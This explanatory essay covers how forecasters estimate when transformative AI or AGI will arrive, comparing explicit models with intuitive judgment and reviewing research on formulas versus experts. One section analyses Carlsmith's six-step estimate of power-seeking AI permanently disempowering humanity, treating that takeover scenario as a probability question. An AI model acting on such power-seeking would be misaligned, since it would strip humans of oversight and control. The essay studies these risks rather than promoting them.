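# Intuition and explicit models in forecasting transformative AI

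## What is being forecast, and why the evidence does not settle it

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of when artificial intelligence will change the economy, or the pace of research, about as much as the industrial revolution did. They come from surveys of AI researchers, prediction platforms, small groups that build mathematical models, and individual writers. No method is generally accepted. Some forecasters calculate a date from explicit assumptions, while others weigh what they know and state a date or a probability without showing each step.

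By November 2026, the published dates were more than twenty years apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert on the institute's panel forecast artificial general intelligence in 2050. Some of that gap is due to timing, because the panel answered in the spring, and Lifland's group moved its dates earlier after reading *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

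But forecasters still disagreed after the assessment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the same document and put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) used OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI to argue that the systems lag far behind what the best-known charts imply.

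### The milestones

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term transformative AI in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers often defined it more concretely, for instance as AI that causes a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. All these versions define transformative AI by its effects on the world.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary widely. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, while Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 to score AI systems on ten mental abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, and GPT-5 scored 57%. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a survey term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey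 by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list eight definitions in use. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose and its four human authors checked and revised it, so it works better as a guide to the literature than as a source of facts.)

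*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a survey that the review draws on heavily, shows how much wording can change a forecast. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about HLMI and about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why machines that beat people at every task should need another 69 years to beat them at every job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires deployment, but Grace's team told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how people respond to a question, which a reader who saw only one of the dates could not detect.

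### How to read a forecast

The single year in a headline is usually a median, the point by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It comes from a probability distribution, in which the forecaster divides 100% among all possible dates, including "never". For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, 30% in the 2030s, 25% in the following two decades and 25% later or never. The median is then the end of 2039. Quoting only that year omits the 20% chance that AGI arrives before 2030, which is what matters for many decisions.

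Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose the same forecaster also gives 80% to each of ten short-range questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a named test by December, and eight of the ten events occur. On those questions the calibration is perfect. The Brier score puts a number on accuracy by averaging the squared gap between each probability p and its outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

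Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. The eight events that happened contribute (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each and the two that did not contribute (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and answering 100% every time would have scored 0.20. A forecaster who gave 90% to the eight events that happened and 20% to the other two would have scored 0.016. Good calibration alone is therefore a modest achievement, because our forecaster knew that about four in five such events happen but not which ones.

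If AGI does arrive in 2029, the forecaster's 20% earns a poor score of 0.64 on that question. But events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so it would take many resolved questions, not just this one, to tell whether the forecaster lacked skill or was unlucky.

### Judgment and models

Forecasters arrive at these probabilities by methods that range from unaided judgment to explicit models. In unaided judgment, which people in the debate call "vibes", though not always as a criticism, the forecaster has not written out the reasons as steps that others can check. An explicit model calculates the forecast from written assumptions, so a reader can change one and see the result. Most published forecasts fall somewhere between the two.

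The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, has one of the most detailed explicit models, and it relies on judgment throughout. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather give up its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally calculated when this milestone would arrive from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The calculation requires an estimate of how long an Automated Coder's horizon would be. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that this is unclear, and that perhaps no finite length would be enough. They add that people disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the horizon should take less time than the one before, and that the different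 answers can yield "vastly different predictions".

A single assumption can also shift a forecast by years. When AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced an earlier version, the forecast date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI in research before that point. In November 2026 the group published "all-things-considered" forecasts alongside its models' outputs, which means its members did not simply adopt the calculated dates.

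Intuitive forecasts can also draw on explicit models. Mowshowitz doesn't calculate his probability, but he reaches it after reviewing trend lines and estimates that other people calculated. The practical question about any forecast is which parts a stranger could check.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No society has yet built AGI, so forecasters have no earlier cases from which to calculate a base rate. They can compare AI with electricity or the industrial revolution, but they have to judge which comparison is apt, because the historical record does not determine it.

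Forecasters can observe performance on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, but this is an imperfect proxy for what they want to predict. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score, yet GPT-4 did not replace the experts. One problem is that test questions can leak into training data. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that some of the questions were in its training data. Naam points to a subtler problem. Benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, so they favour clear-cut problems over the messiness of ordinary work. He credits METR with knowing this and trying to correct for it.

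AI systems' abilities are also very uneven. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a system that beats people in 80% of domains might be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains.

Track records help little because most long-range forecasts cannot be checked yet. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 older predictions of when AI would arrive and could not distinguish expert predictions from non-expert ones, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters have scores on short-range questions, but someone who is well calibrated on next year's test results can still be badly wrong about AGI.

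In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That prediction is now nearly due. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptic tries to make it testable. Someone typically has to do this work after a forecast is made, which leaves room to argue about the result even once the date has passed.

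The most informative data are private. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR disclosed that the company then redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave outsiders to take the conclusions largely on trust.

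Evidence that outsiders cannot see may change the answer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at publicly released models could reasonably have seen one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks that reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Even full access might not settle the question, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

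### What remains once definitions and data are the same

Sarma and colleagues argue that definitions account for only part of the dispute. They say that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both dates and risks. This is plausible, but they cite no study or figure for it. The closest evidence in their review is a tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2025, in which specialists and superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured discussion. The tournament supports the claim only loosely, because it concerned risks more than arrival dates and the two groups had quite different backgrounds. Nobody has measured how many years of disagreement would remain if forecasters shared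 a definition and a set of facts.

The review is more useful on what the remaining disagreement is about. It separates three questions that arguments about "timelines" tend to run together.

One dispute is whether more computing power and data, applied to roughly the present designs, will be enough for AGI. Optimists point to scaling laws, the finding that a model's error falls in a regular way as computing power and data increase, which has held over several orders of magnitude. Sceptics such as Turing Award winner Yann LeCun hold that language models lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan, and that more computing power and data will not supply either. Data may also run short; Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. Both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher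 scores will not change either side's view much. Success or failure on kinds of problems that are new to the systems could.

People who agree on capability can still disagree about diffusion, the speed at which AI spreads through the economy. American factories saw large productivity gains only two to four decades after they first adopted electricity, and regulation, liability and the need for robots could similarly slow AI down. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently able system might help firms install it. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Present statistics do little to settle this disagreement, because effects would be weak so far both if AI spreads slowly and if firms are still making investments that later bring gains.

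The remaining question is whether AI will speed up AI research. If AI systems do a growing share of that research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and years of progress might fit into months. Paul Christiano, who has argued that progress will be more gradual, made that view precise in 2018 by predicting that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years would still be faster growth than any on record, but people would have warning before the one-year doubling. Others expect bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas to limit the pace, however many AI systems a company can run as researchers.

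A company may hand half its research tasks to AI and go no faster than before, if progress has become harder and the extra labour only makes up the difference. The important measure is how much faster AI improves because AI does part of the research, and estimating it requires records that companies keep private. If research speeds up quickly but AI spreads slowly through the economy, the change would happen inside a few laboratories, and national productivity figures might show nothing unusual until long after it began.

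## Arguments for and against writing down a model

Without those records, forecasters who account for AI's effect on AI research have to guess how large that effect is. Some favor entering such guesses in a model and publishing the result, while others object that the arithmetic only makes a guess look like a measurement.

### Numbers that nobody measured

Eli Lifland defended publishing explicit models in 2025, when critics attacked the one behind *AI 2027*, his group's scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. He laid out his argument in steps and asked one critic which step was wrong. He argued that forecasting AGI is important, and that a forecast covering every significant factor needs intuitive estimates for several of them. He considered such a model still worth publishing because it advances public understanding and shows the forecaster's reasoning more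 clearly than a vague justification would.

The critic supported publishing the model but thought the assumptions that mostly determine the answer belonged at the front rather than in appendices, next to tests showing how far the date moves when each one changes. After altering the published code, the critic concluded that two assumptions about accelerating growth almost entirely determined the headline date. Lifland replied that more rigour would have taken much longer and probably led to similar conclusions. They did not resolve this, but they could only have the argument because the critic had public code to rerun, rather than just a forecast of "2027".

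Another worry was that readers would see pages of figures, find the claim crazy, and still feel unable to argue with what looked like serious research. Lifland sympathised, and said he had tried to be clear about how uncertain and "scrappy" the work was. Defenders of such models complain that readers ignore the dozen caveats authors list, then accuse them of false rigour. This complaint is partly fair, but presentation matters too. The scenario's title names a single year, although its supporting forecasts give a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives after 2100 or never.

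Alexander (2013) made the general case for guessed inputs earlier, in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. He argued that arithmetic on rough guesses often beats a direct guess at the answer. One of his examples is a well-known medical puzzle. In its usual version, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Most doctors estimate that a woman with a positive result has about an 80% chance of cancer. But out of 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, and so do about 950 of the 9,900 without it, so the chance is 80 in 1,030, or 7.8%. A doctor who had forgotten the 1% and guessed 3% would calculate about 20%, which is still badly wrong but much closer than the intuitive estimate.

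The puzzle is an unusually favorable example for Alexander's argument, because the formula is a theorem and the doctor has to guess only one input. In AI forecasting, the formula is often a guess too. Alexander wanted the calculated answer as a second opinion, since models and intuition tend to fail in different ways. He didn't claim that it should always override intuition, and he warned that formal reasoning can lead people into absurd bets that common sense would reject.

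His readers raised two objections that still recur. One was that "a 5% chance that my computer breaks this month" sounds like a figure from a technical manual, while "a fairly small chance" doesn't. Another was that multiplying ten or twenty numbers obtained by introspection may compound the errors and give a worse estimate than a direct guess. As a partial remedy, several readers proposed repeating the calculation with other plausible numbers and distrusting the answer if it changes too much.

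### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contains a calculation short enough to test in this way. It estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith was estimating a risk rather than a date, but the method is the same. He split this outcome into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had come true.

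Good Judgment, a forecasting firm, later asked superforecasters for the same six numbers, and Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table shows both sets and the effect of raising each of Carlsmith's numbers by ten points, capped at 100%.

| Step, assuming all those above it | Carlsmith | Ten points higher | Superforecasters |
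|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can plan, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it becomes feasible | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Versions that won't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 50% | 5% |
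| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **5%** | **13%** | **0.2%** |

Few people could say why a step in Carlsmith's model deserves 65% rather than 75%, yet adding ten percentage points to every step multiplies the result by two and a half, and subtracting ten from every step gives 1.6%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the steps, so readers cannot tell which of his judgments changed, or whether several changed slightly.

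Some modellers treat the spread as the main result. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* also multiplied conditional probabilities, but with inputs that ranged over several orders of magnitude. Its best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6%, with better than even odds that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Bates concluded that averages mislead here, but the average is what matters for a single decision that someone must make today. The spread is useful mainly for judging how much they would gain by learning more before deciding.

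When two forecasts disagree, the steps are more informative than the total. Multiplying only the first four rows gives 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters, so they came close to agreeing on the chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Within those rows, the superforecasters thought it likelier that safe systems would be much harder to build, and less likely that the unsafe ones would do so much harm. They and Carlsmith disagreed most on the fifth step, where he gave 40% and they gave 5%, so they should mainly argue about whether people could contain an AI failure of that size. Carlsmith thinks the disagreement on the last step is largely about ethics, which forecasting skill does not settle.

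Separate answers can also reveal possible inconsistencies. The superforecasters gave the first step a probability of 80%, but in a supplementary question they gave AGI by 2070 only 40%. These answers don't contradict each other, because the two milestones are defined differently, but Carlsmith left open whether the definitions justify so large a gap. Other people can also use a model's structure without accepting its numbers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, matched its own claims to Carlsmith's premises.

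### The multiple-stage fallacy

The superforecasters gave 1% when asked directly for the overall probability, about five times the product of their six answers. The gap may be partly an artefact, because the figures are group medians and the product of medians need not match any individual's total. Critics of the method would also predict such a gap because of the multiple-stage fallacy, the mistake of dividing an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and so arriving at a total that is far too low.

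The standard example comes from *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he thought Trump had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each (0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%). By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

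A low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. The mistake was more likely in the later stages, because a candidate who has survived four of them is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances in the fifth and sixth should be higher. Forecasters find it hard to revise their views that much in response to a surprise they have only imagined. Arbital adds that people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, and that some of the stages may be unnecessary. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight in Silver's last stage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, concluded that nobody should use the method.

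This goes too far, because it is a theorem that the probability of A and B both happening is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Any error must come from the numbers people enter. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) a worse example of the fallacy than Silver's. In a reply appended to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Kaufman said that his probabilities were already conditional.

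Carlsmith discussed the problem in his report and answered that a forecaster who compresses the argument, or just states the conclusion, may hide the steps without removing them. Someone who just says "5%" still relies on some view of whether the systems are feasible and whether people could stop them. He also redid the calculation in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He acknowledged that this was a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

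The most careful version of the objection is that a forecaster's errors are correlated across steps. Someone who underrates competitive pressure, for example, will probably misjudge both whether companies build dangerous systems and whether they deploy them. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that this makes multiplied estimates systematically too low. Reviewers who gave a high number on one step of Carlsmith's report tended to give high numbers on others, but the post puts almost no weight on so small a sample and reports seeing no good evidence that such forecasts come out too low in practice. A commenter parodied the argument by putting the chance of not underestimating at 90% for the first stage, 80% for the second and so on down to 50% for the sixth, then multiplying these to conclude that a correct six-stage model has only an 8% chance of existing.

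A forecaster also has to choose which outcome to break into steps. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objected that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. He gave 85% to the first step towards catastrophe and 95% to each of two broader ones, which makes the chance of catastrophe about 77%. Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, similarly thought Carlsmith should have asked how the world reaches a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, since asking only how it avoids catastrophe may push estimates down.

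But this framing has its own bias, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. If any one of ten independent failures would be enough for disaster, the chance of disaster is 65% when each failure has a 10% chance, and 40% when each has a 5% chance. Hardly anyone can tell a 5% hunch from a 10% one, so listing many ways to fail can inflate a risk estimate as easily as listing many requirements can shrink it.

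### Sequence and cluster thinking

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014), Holden Karnofsky had already proposed a different way to use calculations like these. He described sequence thinking as making a best guess on each question in a single model and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means consulting several models, seeing which decision each one supports, and limiting the influence of the shaky ones, however extreme their results.

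His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research towards colonising space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for both, then applies successive cuts to the space charity's figure: 95% because the calculation is speculative, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts favour the other charity, and 95% because vaccination charities have the better track record. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity can still win because the guessed value of a future in space is so large. A cluster thinker can do the same sums, but treats the result as one uncertain argument for the space charity and decides that several solid arguments for the vaccination charity outweigh it. Cluster thinking is therefore different from relying on intuition alone, since both people in the example calculate.

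Karnofsky's main argument is that one missing or badly judged factor can invalidate a whole chain of probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson based an argument for cryonics on ten propositions and gave each a probability of 50–80%, so the probability of all ten is between 0.1% and 11%. If one of them deserved a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson overlooked an eleventh that did, this result would be far too high to be useful. Silver's total was instead too low, because his conditional probabilities were too low, so a reader who distrusts a chain doesn't know whether to raise or lower the result. A model of AGI dates has the same problem, since it may omit a bottleneck that would delay AGI or a second route that would bring it sooner.

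Limiting each model's influence also has drawbacks. Forecasters usually keep the weights in their heads, where nobody else can check them. And Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not necessarily to correct beliefs. Someone can choose the vaccines without settling how likely space colonisation is, but someone who has to give a date for AGI must commit to an estimate. Karnofsky also recommends explicit chains of reasoning for discussion and for finding new ideas, and thinks the world has too few of them. His impression, for which he gave no data, is that people who rely on chains ask naive questions about unfamiliar subjects but eventually understand them more deeply, while cluster thinkers start out with sensible views and improve less with study.

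### Knowledge that people cannot spell out

Defenders of unaided judgment argue that most sound knowledge is hard to put into words. In online arguments about AI timelines, they point out that people can give checkable reasons for very few of their beliefs and mostly get by. A critic of "vibes" replied that everyday beliefs are better founded than this suggests. People whose wet clothes have gone mouldy a few times learn not to leave things damp, whether or not they can explain why, and mathematicians can check proofs for themselves. But nobody has yet seen AGI arrive and learned from misjudging the date, so agreement about it may only mean that people have copied one another. The critic compared this to the origin of Covid, where some communities are sure it came from a market and others are sure it came from a laboratory.

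The reliability of a person's intuition depends on whether they have made many similar judgments and found out reasonably soon how they turned out. A researcher who has trained dozens of models may well have a reliable feel for what the next one will be able to do. But the same researcher has had no such practice at judging whether AGI is ten years away. Forecasts often mix these two kinds of judgment, and it helps to ask for them separately.

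The superforecasters' written arguments did not move Carlsmith much, and he doubted how well their track record carries over to questions about 2070. But he granted that much of forecasting is deciding how much weight to give each consideration, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this, though their written reasons would show little of it. He therefore treated their low estimates as some evidence against his own view and changed his estimate somewhat.

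### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who later argued that AI is a "normal technology", reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy, whether they come from a model or a hunch. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, and that forecasters cannot supply that justification. Insurers can use records of thousands of past accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI causing extinctions. Astronomers can work out the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from many small ones because they understand the physics, but AI has no such theory. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and their judgments differ. In the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues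 reported, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

A good track record would not help much either, they argue, because exaggerating small risks barely changes a forecaster's score. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and those probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take on the order of a trillion questions to be 95% confident that the first would get the better Brier score, because the two differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and by so little that luck outweighs the difference. That number depends on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand would be enough.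 That is still far more than any human forecaster has answered, so the argument holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to imposing burdens on people because of numbers nobody can justify to them. They say they have no objection in principle to probabilities for events that have never happened. Some replies miss this distinction. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian probability, which allows such probabilities. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, comes closer to the issue in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that stated probabilities let people keep track of who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement scenario planning. This is a good argument for forecasting progress, but it supports extinction estimates less, because nobody will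 ever score them.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and they add that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. This part of their essay is weaker. One reader asked how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a defensible political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

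Another reader asked what such a probability assumes about people's efforts to prevent the disaster. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one. The risk from AI can't be calculated this way, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. Forecasts of dates have a similar problem, so Lifland's group makes its forecasts on the condition that nobody deliberately slows development.

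Narayanan and Kapoor's case against forecasting dates is much milder. They favour forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a relevant track record, as long as the milestone is meaningful. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it was of little use to policymakers, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

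### Acting on a flawed forecast

People have to choose careers and governments have to pass laws before anyone knows which forecast is right. After a long technical critique of the *AI 2027* model, the pseudonymous writer titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on "shoddy toy models". He recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI.

Someone who works on AI governance replied, accepting titotal's technical criticisms but disputing his advice. They argued that people who ignore a bad model still act on some model, usually the unstated assumption that staying in their present job will work out. In their view, titotal had warned the few people who might be overreacting to AI and overlooked the many who might be underreacting, since most people do nothing about it. The choices in question also seemed to them like low-risk hedges. For example, a student who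 leaves university for a job at an AI safety nonprofit will probably be fine even if AGI is decades away.

The reply also argued that robust plans may not always exist. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state politics immediately, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade building up expertise, and a compromise between these plans could work poorly on either timeline. But it conceded that in governance a false alarm might do more damage than a late start, because people who raise false alarms lose credibility.

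Inaction also rests on a forecast, but that doesn't make *AI 2027* the right forecast to use. How good a model has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a plan gains G if AGI comes early and loses C if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that it comes early. The plan is worthwhile if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × C. If the gain is four times the loss, p only has to exceed 20%, so a forecaster who says 25% and one who says 60% should both go ahead, without having to resolve their disagreement about the model. If the gain and the loss are equal, p has to exceed 50%. The same two forecasters should then make opposite choices, which gives them a reason to look for a plan that does tolerably well whether or not AGI comes early.

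## What experiments show about judgment and formulas

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with simple formulas since the 1920s, mostly on questions whose answers they could look up within a few years. The formulas did very well, but the results are weaker evidence for explicit models of AI timelines than they seem, because the experiments had features that AI forecasting lacks, and these features matter more than the formulas' overall score.

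### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders released on parole in Illinois. To predict how each one would do, he took 21 facts about them, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who also made predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

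The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of this kind in a 1954 book. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula equalled or beat the experts in all of them, after a correction to one study that Meehl had first scored for the experts.

In 1941 Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting how schizophrenia patients would respond to electroshock therapy. The study is especially relevant to AI forecasting because the scale's inputs were largely opinions. Some items were as vague as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character, and Wittman chose the weights by judgment after reading earlier studies. The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients, while psychiatrists were right for about 45%. So a formula can work well with subjective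 inputs, but there are no outcomes yet for checking a formula that forecasts AGI, as there were for Wittman's scale.

Grove and colleagues later combined 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. As Grove and Meehl summarise them, the formula was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. (The full version, published in 2000, reclassified one of the formula's wins as a tie.) "Clearly better" meant a gap like that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and experience made little difference to how well they did. Experts matched the formula in nearly half the studies but rarely beat it, and the formula is usually cheaper.

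### Why crude formulas work

A formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights to do well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared human judges with formulas that weighted every variable equally and formulas that used random weights. He fixed only the direction of each random weight, so that, for example, better grades always raised the prediction. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of his examples, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column shows the results of regression, which calculates the best weights from past cases, when those weights were tested on new cases.

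| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades of the same students, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The last row's figure for judges is based on only 23 students, because the admissions committee had changed its rating scale. The other rows show the same pattern, though, and equal weights beat regression in three of the four.

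Weights matter so little because different weightings of the same variables produce similar totals. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Regression weights can also reflect chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes estimated that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per variable before its weights predict better than equal weights.

Consistency helps too. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses. For 26 of them, the formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated because, unlike the clinician, it applied the same policy to every patient.

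Experts still have to choose the variables and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought people were good at this but bad at combining the results. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the recorded features did.

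Dawes also considered outcomes that nobody can measure in time, such as a student's professional success twenty years later. For these, he suggested adding up equally weighted indicators, as long as it is known whether each one goes with a better or worse outcome. This is the part of his paper most relevant to AGI, and someone could build such an index from benchmark scores, computing power and spending. But his formulas rank candidates, which is all an admissions committee needs. An index of AI progress could show that 2026 is closer to AGI than 2024 was without showing how far away AGI is.

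### Simple and complex extrapolation

In 1982 Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published the results of a competition to extend 1,001 series of past figures, mostly business and economic data. Entrants had to forecast values that the organisers held back. Complex statistical methods did not generally beat simple ones such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. Averaging the forecasts from several methods also worked well. A competition with 3,003 series, published in 2000, had much the same results.

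Complex methods did better in later rounds. The fourth, in 2018, had 100,000 series, and the winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. It beat the benchmark, an average of three simple smoothing methods, by nearly 10%, but every entry that used only machine learning did worse than the benchmark. In the fifth, in 2020, entrants forecast daily sales at Walmart. Machine learning methods took most of the top places, and the winner beat the best simple benchmark by about 22%, but more than nine in ten teams failed to beat that benchmark.

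Complex methods seem to be worth using when they can learn from thousands of related series. Someone forecasting AI progress has only a few short ones. That is a reason to start with a simple trend and to ask anyone who proposes a more elaborate curve what data support the extra parts. But the competitions covered forecasts of at most six years, and none tested whether a trend would continue until some unprecedented event.

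### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts between the 1980s and 2003. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues wrote that these experts did better than chance but struggled to beat people from other fields. The experts also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from past rates when forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Tetlock and his colleagues rejected the popular summary, repeated in a Long Now Foundation talk announcement, that pundits do no better than a "dart-throwing chimp".

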